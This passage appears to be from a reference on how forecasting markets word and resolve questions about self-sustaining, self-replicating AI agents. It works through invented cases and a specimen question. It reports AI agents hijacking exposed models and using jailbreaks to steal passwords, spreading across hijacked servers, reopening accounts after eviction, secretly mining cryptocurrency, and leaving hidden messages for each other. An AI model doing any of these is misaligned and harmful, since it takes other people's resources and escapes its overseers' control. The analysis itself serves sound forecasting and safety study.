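A contract that depended on intentions caused more anger. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the US would invade. The contract defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and President Trump said that the US would "run" the country. Quartz reported that Polymarket said this was not enough to make the raid an invasion, and that traders accused it of changing the bet afterwards. Polymarket settled the market as "No"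 (DeFi Rate, *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*).

According to Briefly's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out*, the contract relied on "a consensus of credible sources", but even a very credible newspaper can only guess what a government intends. A related contract on US forces in Venezuela resolved YES, and it is much easier to find out where soldiers are than what their government intends.

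Two markets on the same event can also reach opposite results. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES for that contest. Polymarket also had a contract on an AI winning gold, but its criteria named two outside prizes for AI systems as the resolution source, and the last trades listed by Struct valued YES at a tenth of a cent. One of those prizes planned to require that the AI be made public before the contest, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" years earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that traders call someone who loses a well-judged bet this way a "rulescuck".

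The opposite mistake is to write criteria that something unimportant could meet. A critic of Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI noted that its criteria consist of a Turing test and three narrow tasks, one of which is playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The question requires a single system, not several "cobbled together", but the critic argued that someone could still train one model on exactly those tasks and get a YES even if it was no good at anything else. Someone replied that nobody seemed to be doing this. That is more reassuring for a question about general AI than for one about self-sustaining agents, because people have already staged the behaviour of independent agents.

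Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their AI system. Three needed annulling, each because the source meant to supply the answer had no data. A question about an agent's income could easily fail the same way, since nobody is obliged to publish an agent's accounts.

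### Six invented cases

The following cases are all invented, and each comes close to the edge of at least one published question.

1. A trading agent. Its owner gives it $2,000 and tells it to trade cryptocurrency and pay its own bills. In 180 days it gains $1,500 and spends $1,440 on its model and its one server.
2. A worm with an off switch. It carries its own open-weight model, and after seven months it is running on 300 computers at forty companies. Its author could stop every copy with one command but has never sent it.
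3. A scaffold-only agent on stolen access. For eight months it has copied itself among 80 hijacked servers with many different owners, and it uses models that other people pay for. It has never copied any weights.
4. Sixty copies at one cloud company. The agent started with $100, earns its living by translating manuals, and rents sixty virtual machines, each through a separate account. (A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that works like a whole one.) When the company closes nine accounts, the agent opens nine more.
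5. An agent with admirers. It started with $50 and writes a public diary, and in a year 400 strangers send it $12,000. Its bills come to $2,900. It has had to change server companies once, after an eviction.
6. A disputed report. A security firm says that a worm carrying an open-weight model has spread to 70 computers at 25 companies and run for seven months with nobody directing it. The company that trained the model says people must have been directing it.

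The table shows how four published questions would resolve in these cases and gives the wording that decides each ruling. Pfau's question resolves to a year, so a YES for it means the case would determine that year. Manifold's $10,000 question has expired, but its wording is still the best available test of income.

| Case | 50 devices | New hardware (Pfau) | "Rogue AI" incident | $10,000 from $100 |
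|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | NO: one server | NO: it does not spread | NO: no harm | NO: trading excluded |
| Worm with off switch | Probably YES: "control" | YES: a malicious actor's virus | Probably NO: "major" | NO: no income |
| Scaffold-only, stolen access | Disputed: "itself" | Disputed: "component" | Disputed: "not trained to cause harm" | NO: theft excluded |
| Sixty copies, one company | NO: ten devices need another owner | NO: the host is willing | NO: no harm | YES: paid work |
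| Agent with admirers | NO: too few devices | NO: the hosts are willing | NO: no harm | Disputed: "earn" |
| Disputed report | Disputed: "credible" | Pfau decides: "compelling (to me)" | Probably NO: "major" | NO: no income |

Nobody would dispute that all four questions resolve NO for the trading agent. It paid its own bills for six months, but the questions weren't written to detect such an agent.

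### "Itself" and "device"

A Kalshi market on who would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show led to a dispute over that verb. The market had taken more than $47.3 million, according to the law firm Steptoe, when Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's show, dancing and mouthing lyrics. The comparable verb in the 50-device question is "replicates", but the word after it is harder to interpret.

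The scaffold-only agent has replicated itself 80 times if an AI system is mainly its instructions and memories, but never if the system is mainly its weights. The fine print's mention of an instance "copying its weights" favours the weights reading, but the phrase appears only in an example of copies that would not count. The commenter on Pfau's market had raised the same problem.

The second reading seems better because an agent that switches from one company's model to another's keeps its plans, stolen passwords and wallet, and anyone trying to remove it still has the same problem. But under this reading, ordinary malware would count as soon as somebody attached a chatbot to it, so the question should also require that the model choose what the agent does.

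Something close to this case has already happened. In June 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw an attacker use other people's exposed AI models to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* on an agent built to carry out a whole cyberattack without human intervention. The agent takes over unprotected models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). It is nicknamed Skynet and may take up to 100,000 steps without supervision, and its design is self-sustaining, with each break-in providing the resources for the next, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026,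 *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊*).

This is probably the closest any public report has come to describing a self-sustaining agent, but it does not confirm one. Symantec's decoy servers received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Those figures suggest many attacks, but they don't show how many came from this agent, whether its mining ever covered its costs, or whether the attackers had stopped maintaining it. The agent also seems to recruit other people's models into a network, which may not involve copying itself. A trader who held YES on the 50-device question would have a hard time making a case from this evidence, and a resolver would have a hard time judging it if the story grew.

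Skynet would also make the "rogue AI" market hard to resolve. It uses jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, to make hijacked models treat password theft as routine programming work. Such a model meets the literal criteria because it was "not trained to cause harm" and is causing it, but the criteria were meant to detect harmful goals that arise without anyone asking for them.

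The sixty rented copies fail the 50-device question because it requires ten devices with a different owner, and the cloud company owns every machine. It's also unclear whether the copies count as sixty devices, since sixty virtual machines might share two physical computers. The fine print refers to "infected devices", an odd description of servers that a customer has paid for.

A count of devices would also overstate the spread of an agent like the one that needed fifteen TV boxes. A more useful measure would be the number of unrelated organisations that would have to act to remove the agent. That number is forty for the worm and one for the sixty rented copies.

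### "Control"

The worm in the second case does not rely on its author and would spread just as fast if the author died. The 50-device question excludes only replication that relies on continued human control, so YES is the better ruling. Someone who bet on NO would argue that a person who can stop the worm controls it, and that the fine print emphasizes control.

A small change to the program would change the answer to NO. If the worm stopped unless its author sent a code every Monday, it would need a deliberate human signal to keep copying. Yet the author has the same power to end the worm in both versions, either by sending a stop message or by withholding the weekly code.

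Manifold's market on loss of control has a related ambiguity. It counts a system that operates "in ways not intended by its developers", which could mean the company that trained the model or the person who wrote the worm. Only the person who wrote the worm intended its behavior, so it meets this criterion only if "developers" means the company.

### "Credible"

Both sources in the disputed report would ordinarily count as credible. The security firm has seen the infected computers but would gain a lot of publicity from finding the first such agent. The model's maker knows the model best but has an obvious reason to deny that it is running uncontrolled. Metaculus staff could reasonably rule either way, or wait for more evidence until 2030.

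How much the maker's denial should count depends on where the model runs. If the worm called a model on the maker's own computers, the maker might have logs showing a person typing instructions, which would be strong evidence. Here each copy of the worm runs its own weights on a victim's machine, so the maker has no logs. Its denial is an opinion about what its model can do, and the firm's records should count for more.

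Companies sometimes acknowledge such reports. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an obscure German wiki, and OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). But OpenAI could check its own records, which the maker of an open-weight model would not have.

An entry in an official database may be weaker evidence than it appears. The OECD's incident monitor includes *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), but AI wrote the summary from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers on the page not to report it as the organisation's official view. Ten newspapers and a database that all repeat one security firm's claim amount to a single source.

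Automated resolvers could make resolution disputes worse. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents they used to resolve questions tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. The full system, which used a second model to break ties, was right about 95% of the time, but most of its questions concerned public events such as court cases and government policy, where a headline is usually enough to settle the question.

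Manifold's market on serious damage to a major company requires a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the claim is more likely true than not. This is better than a "credible sources" standard because the resolver has to judge whether the claim is true rather than the reputation of whoever makes it, though the resolver still needs to see the records.

### "Self-sustaining"

The trading agent and the agent with admirers both pay their bills. Some readers would call both self-sustaining, while others would say that the first got lucky and the second depends on charity. The $10,000 question has a similar gap. It excludes trading, gambling and theft but apparently not begging, so whether the diary's $12,000 counts depends on whether a gift can be "earned".

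Some forecasters use the similar phrase "self-sufficient AI" to mean a population of AI systems that could survive if there were no people left. Those systems would have to make their own chips and generate their own electricity. None of the six agents here would qualify, because they all depend on human-run power stations. A forecaster using this definition could put the chance before 2030 at close to zero without disagreeing with someone who put the chance of an agent that pays its own bills at 50%.

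At the other extreme, a loosely defined term lets people claim that the event has already happened. In March, the AI researcher Krueger (2026) argued in *Rogue AI is already here* that rogue AI had arrived, citing three incidents in three weeks. In one, a Chinese AI agent diverted computing power to secretly mine cryptocurrency. Someone could call that agent self-sustaining because it took resources nobody had offered, but the account does not show that it spent any cryptocurrency on keeping itself running.

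### A specimen question

The specimen below is this reference's own illustration, and no platform has published it. Its title is "Will an AI agent keep itself running in the wild for 180 days before 2030?" It resolves YES if a single agent meets all of these conditions:

1. Agent. A language model or other foundation model chooses the agent's actions. Copies count as the same agent if earlier copies made them. The weights need not move.
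2. Human input. For 180 consecutive days, nobody knowingly directs or repairs the agent without pay, and the people who launched it give it nothing at all. An off switch that nobody uses makes no difference.
3. Resources. Over those 180 days, the agent's income covers everything it spends, even after the resolver leaves out its largest single receipt and all money from its largest donor. Gifts and completed sales count as income. Stolen computing power counts as a cost of zero.
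4. Survival. The agent runs on real, internet-connected systems outside any test. It is never offline for more than five days in a row, and at least once it recovers after losing a server or account against its will.
5. Confirmation. Two organisations with no financial interest in the agent, or in each other, examine its logs and payment records and publish findings that support the first four conditions.
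6. Dates and resolver. The 180 days must end before 1 January 2030, and both findings must appear before 1 January 2031. Three people, named when the question opens, decide by majority and publish their reasons. If they cannot tell, the answer is NO.

The six cases come out as follows, assuming in every case but the last that two organisations have confirmed the facts.

| Case | Ruling | What decides it |
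|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | NO | Income without its best trade; it also never lost a server |
| Worm with off switch | YES | An unused off switch makes no difference |
| Scaffold-only, stolen access | YES | The weights need not move, and stolen access costs nothing |
| Sixty copies, one company | YES | It replaced the nine accounts it lost |
| Agent with admirers | YES | Gifts count, and no single donor keeps it alive |
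| Disputed report | NO | Only one organisation has examined the records |

The Skynet case that Symantec reported would resolve NO for now. No other firm has reported on it, no accounts are public, and the attackers behind it may still be helping it.

### What the specimen still decides badly

If the trading agent's best trade made $310, excluding it reduces the gain to $1,190, which is $250 less than the agent's costs. This exclusion makes the question less likely to resolve because of luck, but many human traders have a good half-year because of one trade and are still considered self-supporting.

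The rule about losing a server favours badly behaved agents. An agent evicted every month for bad behaviour could qualify in half a year, while one that pays promptly and breaks no rules might never do so.

An agent with sixty copies on one company's cloud would meet the resolution criteria, even though the company could delete them all in an afternoon once it identified them. Requiring two unrelated hosts would fix this, but it would also exclude a profitable agent that had no reason to pay a second company.

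The rule on human help treats money and labour differently. If an admirer spends ten minutes getting the diary agent past a login page, the 180-day count restarts, but it continues if the admirer sends $5 and the agent hires a freelancer to do the same job. The difference is hard to defend on principle, but payments leave records that a resolver can use to check whether the agent could have kept going without that person's support.

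Condition 2 also requires proof that nobody directed the agent, but the panel would have to settle for a thorough search that found no hidden instructions.

In the disputed case, the confirmation rule may cause a true report to resolve NO. The 25 companies would want to clean their computers the day they heard from the security firm. Unless the firm had already saved complete copies, the second organisation might have nothing to examine.

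Finally, the panel would need weeks to review six months of logs and payments from an agent that may be lying about itself, and somebody would have to pay for that work. By comparison, the human expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues, with some help from AI, needed an average of 13 minutes per question.

### Strict wording or a trusted resolver

Making the wording stricter to avoid these problems can draw objections too. The criteria in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required that something happen "directly and unambiguously". A trader objected that nothing would ever meet that standard and resolve YES, and that the result "will say more about the resolver than the question". The creator answered that some of the criteria were deliberately strict to keep out speculation and rumours.

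Strict and loose wording each have an advantage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a self-sustaining agent exists by the deadline. Under strict wording, the question resolves YES in half of the cases where one exists and never when none does. Under loose wording, it resolves YES in 95% of the cases where one exists, but also in 10% of the cases where none does.

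| | Strict wording | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 20% | 44% |
| Chance the event happened, after a YES | 100% | 86% |
| Chance the event happened, after a NO | 25% | 4% |

The loose question's 44% would inform people who read only the title much better than the strict question's 20%. They can trust a YES more on the strict question and a NO more on the loose one. Most questions about dramatic events resolve NO, so the reliability of a NO deserves more attention than it gets.

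But the advantage depends on the resolver. If a careless resolver produced a false YES 30% of the time, the correct forecast would rise to 56%, and after a YES there would be only a 68% chance that the event had happened. Uncertainty about the criteria can also change a forecast greatly. An Astral Codex Ten reader who saw a list of questions without their criteria, including one about an AI song, gave estimates between 5% and about 80% "depending on the judging criteria".

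A trusted resolver worked fairly well in the longest argument over the maths olympiad. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, acknowledged that an AI had done it. They had staked their reputations on opposing predictions, but an admission from the loser would be hard to dispute. Traders argued for some time about whether a new model could qualify by taking the 2024 exam. Christiano then commented that only the 2025 exam would count, because the AI had to exist before the contest. This left a trader on the other side without an argument.

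That ruling came months before the contest, and its timing matters as much as who made it. Polymarket clarified its Venezuela contract after the raid, when any reading would cost somebody money. A resolver for a question about AI agents should publish rulings on hypothetical cases when the question opens and rule on new ones as traders raise them. The six cases above would be a reasonable start.

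Resolution criteria need stricter wording when the stakes are higher, because traders who usually just complain about losing play money may hire lawyers over $10,000. Manifold closed a version of the olympiad market that paid redeemable prizes because, according to a comment on the site, the criteria were "not really good enough" for a prize market.

A question about a self-sustaining agent is probably best resolved by combining strict thresholds with human judgment. Days survived, income and the number of confirming organisations can have strict thresholds, because two honest people with the same records would get the same numbers. Deciding whether somebody was directing the agent will always take some judgment, and it is better for named people to make that judgment than to leave it implicit in a word like "autonomous".

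### Splitting the event into linked questions

A platform could also replace the specimen with four questions, each adding a condition to the one before. The prices below are invented.

| Question | Price |
|---|---|
| An agent runs in the wild for 180 days without unpaid human help | 60% |
| The same agent also covers its costs | 30% |
| It also recovers after losing a server against its will | 24% |
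| Two organisations also confirm all of this | 12% |

Dividing each price by the one above gives the chance traders assign to each step if the earlier ones are met. They give an agent that runs for 180 days a 50% chance of covering its costs. If it does, they think it has an 80% chance of also surviving an eviction, and then a 50% chance of being confirmed twice. The final 12% alone does not show whether traders doubt the technology, the income or the investigators.

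The linked questions also handle the awkward cases better. For the trading agent, the first question would resolve YES, and the second would resolve NO because the agent made only one good trade. If records from one organisation were enough for the first three questions, those could resolve YES on the disputed report while the last resolved NO, which would fairly reflect what people knew.

The wording has to make clear that all four questions refer to the same agent. Otherwise, a forgotten program funded by a large gift could satisfy the first question and an agent running a profitable business with a helpful owner could satisfy the second, even though neither agent satisfied both.

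Few people forecast on these subjects, so splitting one question into four could leave too few traders on each. If a group the size of the 50-device market's were divided evenly among the four, each question would have four or five traders, and one person with a strong opinion could set the price. A platform could reduce the problem by letting each forecaster enter estimates for all four questions together, with software to reject impossible answers, such as a higher probability that an agent runs and covers its own costs than that it runs at all.
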